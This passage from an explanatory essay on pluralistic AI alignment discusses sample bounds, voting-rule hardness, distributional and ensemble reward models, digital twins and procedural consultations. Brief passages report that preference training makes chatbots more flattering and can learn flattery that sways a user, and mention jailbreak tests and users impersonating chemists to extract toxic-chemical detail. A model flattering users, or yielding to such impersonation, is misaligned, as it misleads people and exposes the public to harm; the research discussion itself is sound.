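The definition of representativeness is weaker than its name suggests, because it only requires the developer to know the average opinion, not to act on it or to protect anyone who differs from it. If everyone on Earth hated a policy and the reward model predicted this correctly, the policy would count as perfectly representative.

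There is also a problem with the more detailed version of the bound, which is

κ × 2^d / (ε² n δ)

The paper doesn't define κ, and it uses n elsewhere for the size of the population. If κ is 1, d is 50, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001, serving a million people would require about 10^16 operations, which one modern AI chip can perform in seconds. Serving eight billion people would require 8,000 times fewer operations, because n is in the denominator, so the bound can't show that large populations make alignment intractable.

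### How many people a developer has to ask

The sample figure is easier to check. Suppose a developer wants to know how highly the world's adults rate a response on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer asks n people, each chosen independently and at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of a misleading sample:

P(the sample average is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

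For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05. With ε at 0.01, this gives

n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445

About 18,400 people are enough for either a large city or the whole world, because the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the population. Asking 10 million people would reduce the error to about 0.0004, but few developers would need that much precision.

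A figure in the tens of millions makes more sense if the developer wants a separate average for each of many groups. With 1,000 groups, there are 1,000 chances of a misleading sample, so each group needs a larger sample. To have 95 per cent confidence that all the averages are within 0.01, the developer must ask about 53,000 people in each group, or 53 million in total. If an error of 0.03 is acceptable, the total falls to 5.9 million, which is still about 25 times the number of comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset. These totals are large, but they grow only slightly faster than the number of groups, which is far slower than exponential growth.

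A more serious obstacle is that Hoeffding's inequality assumes random selection, whereas annotators are people who signed up for the work. If 40 per cent of the world's adults prefer a response but 55 per cent of the available annotators do, the developer's estimate will be close to 55 per cent however many annotators take part. Better recruitment can reduce this error.

### Where the exponential comes from

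The calculation so far covers one question, but a chatbot has to answer an enormous number. Suppose that 50 yes-or-no facts could affect the best advice about the family loan, such as whether the brother has a job and whether the user has children. These facts can combine in about 1.1 quadrillion (2^50) ways. How much the developer has to learn depends on how the facts jointly affect the best advice.

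| Assumption about the value of lending | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount | 51 |
| Each pair of facts can also have an effect of its own | 1,276 |
| The value in one context reveals nothing about any other | 1.1 quadrillion |

Only the last assumption produces exponential growth, even if the system serves just one person. Diversity adds much less. If everybody has a separate set of values to learn, the data and computation required are multiplied by the number of people. Sahoo and colleagues give another formula, in which the number of samples is proportional to the number of people times the number of possible disturbances. They call this exponential, but that is true only if the number of possible disturbances grows exponentially.

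(Diversity does produce exponential growth in the unanimity method of Shirali and colleagues, but fitting a reward model for each type avoids this.)

The other possible source is an adversary. Sahoo and colleagues describe an ideal policy that does as well as possible under the worst disturbance, and they note that finding that disturbance can be extremely hard. But their definition of robustness is much weaker. It covers disturbances drawn at random, and a policy can fail on a small share of them and still count as robust.

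A developer can test this by sampling. If a policy passes on 3,000 randomly drawn disturbances, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand. Asking enough people about each disturbance to be sure of the average would take roughly 200 million judgements, and it would take no more if there were 2^100 possible disturbances instead of 2^50.

Running this test on a policy is easier than finding a policy that passes it. The test also offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one context in which the policy fails. The exponential cost therefore arises when contexts have no pattern and the policy must be safe in every one, even if everybody wants the same things.

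### What it costs to reach agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a conclusion similar to the trilemma's but provides theorems. The framework has N agents, which are people and AI systems, and M tasks, which are objectives such as honesty or privacy. Each task has up to D states, or situations that could affect how well the objective is met, and a function gives each state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, on every task, any two of them expect values within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

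A user and a chatbot are assessing one task, whether to lend money to the user's brother. He either has a job or doesn't, and his debts are either small or large, so there are four states, all equally likely. The user knows whether he has a job, and the chatbot has seen bank statements that show whether his debts are small. Lending has a value of 1 if he has a job and small debts, and 0 otherwise. If he has a job but large debts, the user expects a value of one half, while the chatbot expects 0.

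The user reports "one half". The chatbot can infer that the brother has a job, because the user would otherwise have reported 0. It can now identify the state and replies "0", which the user accepts. Two short messages are enough in all four states.

The user and the chatbot in this example disagree only about facts, because the framework requires both to assign the same value to lending in each state. If one person put family first and another put savings first, they could still disagree even after sharing everything there is to know about the brother. Nayebi's framework can treat family and savings as two tasks and measure the resources needed to agree about each, but it doesn't determine which should come first.

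The main bounds for agents with unlimited computing power are these, leaving out constant factors:

| Method of communication | Bound |
|---|---|
| Any method | At least M N² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case |
| Methods of a certain kind in which each bit can shift beliefs only so far | At least M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits in the worst case |
| Nayebi's own method | At most M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

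Here ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. N is squared because every pair of agents has to agree. With one task and two agents, the last bound is about D + 1/(ε²δ²), again ignoring constants. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this comes to 11,000 messages for a thousand states and about a quadrillion for 2^50 states. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the number of states doesn't matter if the agents start from the same beliefs.

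#### Many values

The bound for any method is polynomial and too small to support Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. Doubling the number of values only doubles it. For 100 values, 1,000 agents and an ε of 0.01, it comes to about 660 million bits, or 80 megabytes. With 18,445 agents, the number in the Hoeffding calculation, it is about 28 gigabytes. The true requirement may be much higher, since this is only a lower bound and these figures leave out its constant.

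The resources required grow exponentially if the number of values does, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for every state. This example again assumes that contexts have no pattern. People may have very many values, but the theorem doesn't show that they have a different one for every situation. Nayebi's advice to concentrate on a small set of widely shared values may be good, but it follows from the theorem only if the number of values is enormous.

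#### Many states

The results about large state spaces are more worrying. Real agents have limited computing power and have to learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. For such agents, Nayebi's upper bound on the time needed is exponential in D. In one example, two agents start with the same beliefs and have to agree on one task, with ε and δ both at one half. Even then, the method could take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits.

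That figure is an upper bound for one method, which must also make the agents' messages hard to distinguish from those of perfect reasoners. A bound that large makes the method's guarantee useless in practice, but it doesn't show that two agents need that long to agree.

A lower bound is better evidence of difficulty, and Nayebi proves one for methods of this kind. The proof uses a "needle", a rare state that accounts for the difference between two agents' beliefs. If the needle's probability is about e^−D, where D is the number of states, the agents need on the order of e^D samples to find it. Similarly, an event that happens once in a million cases takes about a million random samples to find. With 50 states, the needle's probability would be about 2 in 10^22.

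Missing such an event hardly changes the average of a score between 0 and 1, so the result matters mainly when a single failure would be catastrophic. It also assumes random sampling, but testers can search for dangerous cases deliberately. Nayebi recommends that they focus on the situations where safety matters most instead of trying to cover everything evenly. In a talk in June 2026, he called the number of states the biggest concern for agents with limited computing power. The proof needs only one task and two agents, so this difficulty doesn't depend on the diversity of people's values.

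### When patterns make learning cheap

Preferences should be easier to learn when they follow a simple pattern. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves a version of this for collective decisions. The population and the number of issues may both be infinite. The developer sees a random sample of judgements, each from one person on one issue, and chooses one of a set of candidate rules to decide all the issues.

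The number of judgements needed depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. Qiu measures this by the VC dimension, a standard measure in learning theory. For yes-or-no issues, it is the largest number of issues for which the candidate rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules that add up weights for 50 facts and answer "yes" above some threshold have a VC dimension of 51. If the rules can answer each of the 2^50 contexts separately, the VC dimension is 2^50. It is enough to have

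(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

judgements, where V is the VC dimension, δ is the accepted chance of failure and c is an unspecified constant. If c were 1, the developer would need about 200,000 judgements to learn the 51 weights and threshold settings with an ε of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, or 5.9 million with an ε of 0.01. The rule that agrees with the most judgements in the sample will then agree with nearly as many in the whole population as the best candidate would, falling short by at most 2ε.

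As in the Hoeffding calculation, the size of the population doesn't matter. Qiu also considers issues with more than two possible outcomes. If the developer knows nothing about how the issues are related, the number of judgements needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of issues, but may be lower if the issues are correlated.

This theorem gives only limited reassurance. It counts a rule as successful if the rule matches as many judgements as possible, so a minority could lose on every issue and the rule would still count as successful. For a language model with billions of adjustable parameters, such formulas can also require more data than anyone has. Language models often learn from much less, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

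Preferences must still follow some pattern to be learnable. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) examines systems that offer a short list of responses without knowing the reward function. It defines an "alignment dimension", which is similar to the VC dimension but counts pairs of responses. If the possible reward functions can produce every pattern of winners on arbitrarily large sets of pairs, no learning method works with any finite amount of data. This limit is fundamental for a developer who assumes nothing about what people might want, but a developer can avoid it by assuming that similar situations usually call for similar answers.

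Patterns among people can also reduce these requirements. In the method of Brodkey and colleagues, for example, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the part of the requirement that depends on the number of groups. Sahoo and colleagues themselves suggest, without proving it, that if people fall into clusters, a system that asks only where it is uncertain could reduce the number of samples from about n to about √n. For a million people, that would mean asking on the order of a thousand. Developers can reduce the number further if each person's preferences are a mixture of a few common profiles, because a few answers may then be enough to place a new user.

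### Voting rules that are hard to compute

Even with all the data, a developer may struggle to calculate the result. Kemeny's rule, proposed by John Kemeny in 1959, selects the ranking that contradicts as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. The majorities in the Oakland school board election formed a cycle, so any ranking has to reverse at least one of them. Kemeny's rule reverses the narrowest, Manigo's over Hutchinson, and ranks Hutchinson first, Resnick second and Manigo third.

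Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, but ten can be ranked in 3.6 million and twenty in about 2.4 × 10^18. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm that solved every case would also provide one for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

In practice this often matters little. If majority preferences contain no cycles or ties, they already form the Kemeny ranking, and a computer can find it by sorting. If there are cycles, the computer can often divide the options into blocks so that every option in a higher block beats every option in a lower one. It then has to search only within each block.

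Even one large block can be manageable. A method that builds up the best ranking from smaller sets of options takes about 20 million steps for twenty options, which a computer can do in less than a second. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of options, but this doesn't matter to a developer who ranks only a handful of responses to each prompt. Developers can also accept a ranking that is nearly the best, or choose a different rule. For a fixed list of responses, Borda and Copeland scores require only counting, and standard methods find maximal lotteries in polynomial time.

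Worst-case hardness matters more when someone is deliberately looking for the worst case. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions can benefit from finding an unusual prompt, while voters ranking responses to a loan question have no reason to make the computation difficult.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about computational hardness. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of short logical conditions, and the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a faster method, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model.

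None of the bounds in this section depends on that hypothesis. Nayebi and Qiu count messages, bits and samples, which a faster algorithm for 3-SAT can't reduce. Sahoo and colleagues don't mention the hypothesis. The case against a polynomial-time method for Kemeny's rule depends on the belief that P is not equal to NP, which is still unproven.

The refutation doesn't make any practical calculation faster either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses, more than any computer could store.

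## Modelling groups and individuals separately

Fitting a reward model for every group, or even every user, multiplies the work of preference learning but doesn't make it grow exponentially. Developers therefore don't have to force everybody's preferences into one score. How far they can separate those preferences depends on the data they have. Some methods need only anonymous comparisons, while others require records of which choices came from the same person.

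### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how ordinary training mixes different standards, also proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. In one version, the network produces an average and a standard deviation for each response, and the score is treated as a random draw from the bell curve they define. The predicted chance that an annotator will prefer response A to response B is the chance that a draw for A is higher than a draw for B. Training adjusts both numbers until the predictions fit the annotators' choices.

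Suppose the advice to lend has an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a kind refusal has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Lending wins 54 per cent of their comparisons, but its 10th percentile is −1.6, compared with 0.5 for the refusal. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people hate can rank responses by their 10th percentile, which would favour the refusal.

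One anonymous comparison per person is enough data to detect a divisive response, because such a response sometimes loses even to a bad one. For example, lending loses 7 per cent of the time to a response with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the refusal almost never does.

In the researchers' jailbreak test, an ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferred the harmful response 25 per cent of the time. Ranking responses by a low percentile reduced that figure but slightly lowered accuracy about helpfulness.

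A wide range of scores suggests that something is missing, but it doesn't show whether annotators want different things, read the question differently or find it hard to decide. This version also draws the two scores independently, so it can't capture that the people who like lending are the ones who dislike refusing.

### Sorting people into groups

A developer can represent that fact by fitting a mixture, which is a separate reward model for each of several groups. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to protect the worst-off group. They found the groups from annotators' choices by alternating between sorting annotators into groups and refitting each group's model.

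Sorting people this way requires several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and the first group's model gives a refusal a 70 per cent chance of being picked, while the second group's model gives it 30 per cent. Someone who picks the refusal in a single comparison has a 70 per cent chance of belonging to the first group. If they pick it in four out of five comparisons, the chance is 93 per cent.

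The groups in that experiment were simulated, and each kept the same preference across all prompts. A real person may side with the cautious group about loans and the generous one about charity. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that methods of this kind assume each group's preferences are stable across contexts. Sorting people by age or politics instead doesn't avoid the problem, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Dividing people into smaller groups improves the fit but leaves less data for each group.

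### An ensemble that matches the split

Halpern and colleagues model preferences without sorting people into groups. They fit an ensemble, a small set of reward functions whose weights add up to one. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration.

In the earlier lecture example, 60 annotators ranked the responses A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A. Two functions with those rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, exactly reproduce the shares of annotators who preferred A to B (60 per cent), A to C (60 per cent) and B to C (100 per cent). The best single set of scores predicted 42, 78 and 82 per cent.

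The number of functions needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. If a developer could copy the rankings of k people drawn at random, the squared error on a pair on which people split p to 1 − p would average p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some set of 25 functions must therefore have an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points.

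A perfectly calibrated ensemble provably exists, but Halpern and colleagues show that finding one is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so they build an approximate one in stages. They train the first function on how the annotators split, then add functions trained on the remaining errors, readjusting all the weights each time, until the ensemble stops improving.

The method doesn't need annotators' identities, but several people must judge each comparison. Four people give only a rough estimate of the split. If the true split is 60 to 40, the share among four annotators typically misses it by 24 percentage points, so even a perfect ensemble would appear to have a squared error of 0.06. This sampling error doesn't affect which ensemble looks best, because it adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error.

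For their main experiment, the researchers trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B. People had judged the responses in three of the datasets, and ten reward models served as the annotators in the fourth. On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four functions matched the splits among annotators better than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

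That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because its single function has to predict that all annotators will choose the same response in each pair. In MultiPref, one of the datasets, an average of 63 per cent of annotators chose the majority response, so the benchmark's squared error is at least 0.137 (0.37²). Predicting an even split on every pair would give an error of at most 0.065. Two opposite functions with equal weights make that same prediction, even though they contain no information about the annotators. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be a harder benchmark to beat, because it can also predict divided votes, such as 60 per cent to 40.

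The functions did learn to favour different answers. When asked whether the Bible is based on facts, for example, one favoured a single short sentence and another favoured an answer about the book's value to believers. But all five answers the researchers list are cautious and neutral, so they differ more in tone and length than in belief. The same starting model generated all the candidate answers, and a reward function can't select a view that none of them expresses.

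Matching every pairwise split also doesn't reveal how people rank the options. Suppose annotators split evenly on all three pairs of A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, so B is nobody's favourite. Or half may rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so B is the favourite of half the annotators. Halpern and colleagues accept that pairwise data can't settle this, and aim only for an ensemble that fits the data. A developer who needs to know people's favourites has to ask them to choose from larger sets.

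An ensemble can also contain a function with extreme views. The researchers prove that a developer can drop the functions that disagree most with the population while keeping the ensemble fairly well calibrated. But this guarantee is of little use when disagreement is common. In MultiPref, even the best possible function would disagree with at least 37 per cent of the judgements, so no function could disagree three times as often, which would exceed 100 per cent. Where the guarantee does apply, a dropped function may represent a small minority that the ensemble was supposed to include.

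### Placing a person from a few choices

A personal reward model needs to learn someone's preferences from far fewer answers than an ordinary reward model requires. One approach is to assume that people's preferences combine a few common components. The developer first learns a small number of shared scores from many annotators' choices, with each choice linked to the person who made it. Each user's reward is then a weighted sum of these scores, so the developer only has to learn the weights for a new user.

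Suppose there are two shared scores, family and savings. Advice to lend scores 2 points higher than advice to refuse on family and 1 point lower on savings. For a user with weights of 0.7 on family and 0.3 on savings, lending leads by 1.1 points overall, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 75 per cent chance that the user chooses it. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, lending trails by 0.4 points and the chance is 40 per cent. If a new user answers five questions like this one and always chooses the advice with the higher family score, those answers are 23 times as likely with the first set of weights as with the second.

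The speed comes from assuming that everyone fits somewhere in the shared space. Someone whose religion forbids lending at interest may care about neither family nor savings in this case, and no mixture of the two scores represents their view. Halpern and colleagues note that personalised methods sometimes depend on strong assumptions of this kind.

A developer with a long record of each person's answers can make weaker assumptions. For each of their four annotators, Chen and colleagues trained a separate add-on to a small language model, using that person's labels and explanations. They then trained each add-on further to prefer the person's own explanation of an item to another annotator's, which was less typical of that person but not wrong.

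They compared this with prompts containing up to 50 of the person's past answers, a written profile of the person, or both. Prompting gave weak and unstable imitations. The add-ons did better, and the extra training made the output easier to recognise as a particular person's. The study shows that a model can learn an individual's habits of judgement, but few chatbot users will label and explain enough examples for this method.

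### Showing, adapting and matching

A developer who has trained a policy on each of several reward models still needs a rule for choosing what the chatbot shows a user. Halpern and colleagues describe three options, drawing on earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues.

In balanced pluralism, the chatbot collects an answer from every policy and shows them side by side or merges them into one. The user with the unreliable brother would read a case for lending and a case for refusing. This works for advice and for debates about public policy, but it works badly when the chatbot must choose a single action, such as explaining how to make a poison or declining.

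Steerable pluralism means choosing the policy that best matches the user. A user who puts family first would get advice to lend, and one who puts savings first would get advice to refuse. This approach can give every user what they prefer, but only if the system identifies their preferences correctly.

With distributional pluralism, the chatbot picks a policy at random, in proportion to the policy's weight, so that its answers match the population's spread. If 60 per cent of users want advice to lend and the rest want advice to refuse, users receive the advice they prefer 52 per cent of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Advising everyone to lend would satisfy 60 per cent. A chatbot can therefore match the population perfectly and still give fewer users the advice they want than a simple majority rule would. Matching the spread makes more sense for writing stories, where variety is itself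 valuable, or for simulating a survey.

Halpern and colleagues add that these approaches may not suit highly contested subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They also report that a single model told to adopt a given point of view often gives inconsistent or stereotyped answers, which is one reason they train several models.

### How well AI systems predict individual people

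Steering depends on how accurately a system can predict one person. Psychologists have the largest collections of individual choices, and Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur (2025) by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on them. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks, and Centaur predicted behaviour better than every model built for a single task. It also improved predictions for people and experiments that were not in its training data.

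Outperforming other models doesn't by itself show how close Centaur comes to the limit set by people's inconsistency. Much of the debate concerns what the model explains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recounts that Binz and colleagues presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli replies that it is a model of behaviour without cognition. This objection matters for preference learning because predicting what someone does doesn't reveal what they want, as in Ruth's case.

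Another line of work simulates particular people from what they have said about themselves. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered General Social Survey questions in each person's place. The model scored 85 per cent on a measure that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as the model's accuracy divided by the person's accuracy in reproducing their own answers two weeks later.

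Simulations of real individuals are now called digital twins. Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 Americans using the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which contains the participants' answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted held-back answers with 72 per cent accuracy. That was 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency, which implies that their consistency was about 82 per cent.

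A model can score above 100 per cent on this scale. Someone who repeats 68 per cent of their choices may have steady leanings that a model could use to predict their choices 80 per cent of the time, which gives a score of 118 per cent. The bigger problem is that a high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the individual, because different people give similar answers to many questions.

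Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. The researchers gave the same questions to each person's twin and compared the twins with simulations that had less information.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
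|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| None (answers drawn at random) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Safe guesses score well on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the middle would score 0.75. Correlation is more informative because it shows whether the twins that give high answers belong to the people who do. The correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The full record does improve on demographics by this measure, but only slightly.

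Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. If nearly everyone approves of honesty and disapproves of queue-jumping, a system that predicts the average answer for every person will score very well by Park and colleagues' method, even though it can't tell one person from another.

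The twins were also poor substitutes for a group. Their average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare with the error from surveying only ten or so people. The twins' answers varied less than people's, reflected stereotypes and were too rational. The study tested only twins made by placing the whole record in the prompt, and the researchers published their data so that others could try better methods.

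In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain how a simulation can be right about a population but uninformative about its members. Shuffling the digital twins' answers among the people in each experimental condition would leave every average unchanged, but the answers would be matched to the wrong people. Conversely, twins that all answer ten points too high may still rank people correctly, and a few human answers are enough to correct the shift.

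Researchers reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants and found that the participants' AI twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. Researchers can combine twins' answers with those of a smaller human sample, but how much smaller depends on the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they model. At a correlation of 0.20, by the standard formula, they can recruit at most 4 per cent fewer people, however many twins they add.

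The questions in those studies may have had little to do with the information in the twins' records. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how Democrats and Republicans believe the other party sees them, where knowing someone's party should help. They also tried newer models and richer records, which improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of people needed.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. This keeps the average error low but produces large errors for people who score unusually high or low on a trait. GPT-4, an older model, was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. The accuracy of current digital twins is therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot could adapt to unusual people, who have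 the most to gain from it.

### Do more capable models predict people better?

If predicting people were a skill like any other, it should improve as models get better at everything else. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something close to this in August by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, using 92 pairs. They estimate that one researcher's scores predict another's preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, and almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

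Even the 60 per cent is weak evidence of skill, because the best of twenty models guessing independently on 92 pairs would typically score about that. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't show which models are better.

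The researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussing the proposals, partly because some had misread a proposal. Discussing them in pairs and keeping only confident judgements raised agreement to 68 per cent, and keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores raised it to 77. So *TASTE* measures whether a model can predict a considered judgement that experts share, which should be easier than predicting what one of them likes. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal, nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

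A model may become better at choosing research without becoming better at predicting what researchers would choose, because it can disagree with experts and still be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The proposals involved the same tasks and methods as the papers but seldom the same concrete approaches.

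Mowshowitz (2026) offers some anecdotal support from ordinary use, writing in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and Centaur's results suggest that a developer could probably improve this skill by training for it directly. This evidence shows that developers can't count on general progress to remove the problem, but it doesn't show that the limit is fundamental.

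### What separate models leave undecided

Even if these problems were solved and a chatbot could predict each user's choices as well as their consistency allows, it would still be learning from approval. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made models more flattering, and a personal model can learn which flattery works on its user. If two users ask whether to lend money to a brother, one may like to hear that he is generous, and the other that she is too clever to be fooled. Both may rate the answer highly and then lend or refuse for a bad reason.

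Optimisation can also narrow what one person sees, just as it suppresses minority views in a population. If a user prefers the family-minded answer 60 per cent of the time, its lead is 0.41, and with β at 5 the trained model will give that answer 88 per cent of the time. The user then has fewer chances to choose anything else, so later data will make the preference look stronger than it was. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because they fear that extreme personalisation creates echo chambers. A small ensemble limits how closely the answers can follow a user, but if the system always matches a user to the same function, that user still hears only one side.

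A developer can counter this by occasionally showing an answer from another policy and recording the user's reaction, at some inconvenience to the user. But here again, the developer can't tell from clicks how much variety is good for people who haven't asked for it.

Personal models also need personal information. The digital twins in the study by Peng and colleagues drew on about 128,000 characters per person, including income, religion, politics and the results of cognitive tests, but this raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone. Removing names may not be enough to protect people, because a record detailed enough to imitate them can also identify them. Chen and colleagues could tell their four annotators apart by their judgements and explanations.

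New users and people who say little pose the opposite difficulty. Without a record of their choices, a system has to start from what is common, so it again defaults to the majority's preferences. People with rare preferences also have to provide more evidence before the system can identify them. In the example with the family and savings scores, five family-minded choices are 23 times as likely from the first kind of user as from the second. If both kinds are equally common, a user who makes those choices has a 96 per cent chance of being the first kind. If only one user in 20 is of the first kind, the chance is only 55 per cent. Asking more questions solves this if the user is willing to answer them.

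More data about users can't settle how a chatbot should treat other people. A restaurant owner may want a hundred fake reviews that accuse a rival of poisoning customers. An accurate model of the owner will predict that the reviews would please them, and the rival isn't in the conversation. The developer could also model the rival's preferences, but would then have two conflicting scores and need a rule for weighing them. Separate models remove the need to aggregate preferences only when the answer given to one person has no serious effect on others.

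The same is true of limits on what a chatbot will give its users. If it gives more detailed answers about toxic chemicals to people who seem to be chemists, others have a reason to write like chemists. A developer can verify some credentials, but still has to decide who qualifies, how much risk the public should bear and which requests to refuse from everyone. Users will disagree about these decisions too, but the same rules have to apply to all of them.

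## Settling disagreement by procedure

People often accept rules they wouldn't have chosen. A driver who would like a limit of 40 on her street may keep to 30 because the council consulted the residents, and because she wants her neighbours to keep to it too. Some philosophers and AI researchers think developers should aim for this kind of acceptance when users disagree about what a chatbot may do. They think the sum of everybody's preferences is the wrong target, even if a developer could calculate it.

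### The case against adding up preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan, Carroll and colleagues reject four assumptions that they call "preferentist". The first two are that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that being rational means maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. The other two are that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

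The first assumption normally requires everyone to be able to rank any two options. Suppose someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither, even if she were offered an extra £100 to move. If she thought the options equally good, the £100 would decide it, so her preferences are incomplete. No pair of scores can represent them, because equal scores would mean she thought the options equally good and unequal scores would mean she preferred one. If a form makes her choose anyway, the developer can't tell her answer from a real preference.

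The best argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person maximises expected utility, that the AI system does too, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the system respects unanimous preferences. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't apply to people whose preferences are incomplete, and choosing the weights requires a further ethical argument. Tan and colleagues accept that scores work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people will trade quality against cost. They object to using scores for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

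Tan and colleagues also point out that the answer depends on what the developer asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether it should generate them. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate standards for each role it plays. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Annotators in RLHF already do something like this when they judge which response is more helpful or less harmful, because they apply a standard rather than say what they want for themselves. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others directly. It would give a woman who is thinking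 of emigrating the facts she needs without choosing for her, and it wouldn't write fake reviews for a restaurant owner, however much he wanted them.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) develops this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Gabriel and Keeling criticise two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", for giving too little guidance when a system affects several parties and for not taking seriously the need to justify the system's behaviour to those parties. The restaurant owner's rival, for example, has a claim not to be slandered, even though he never uses the chatbot. On their account,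 the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces, so a developer needs to know what such a process looks like.

### Two public consultations

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe the resulting language model was the first trained on principles from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

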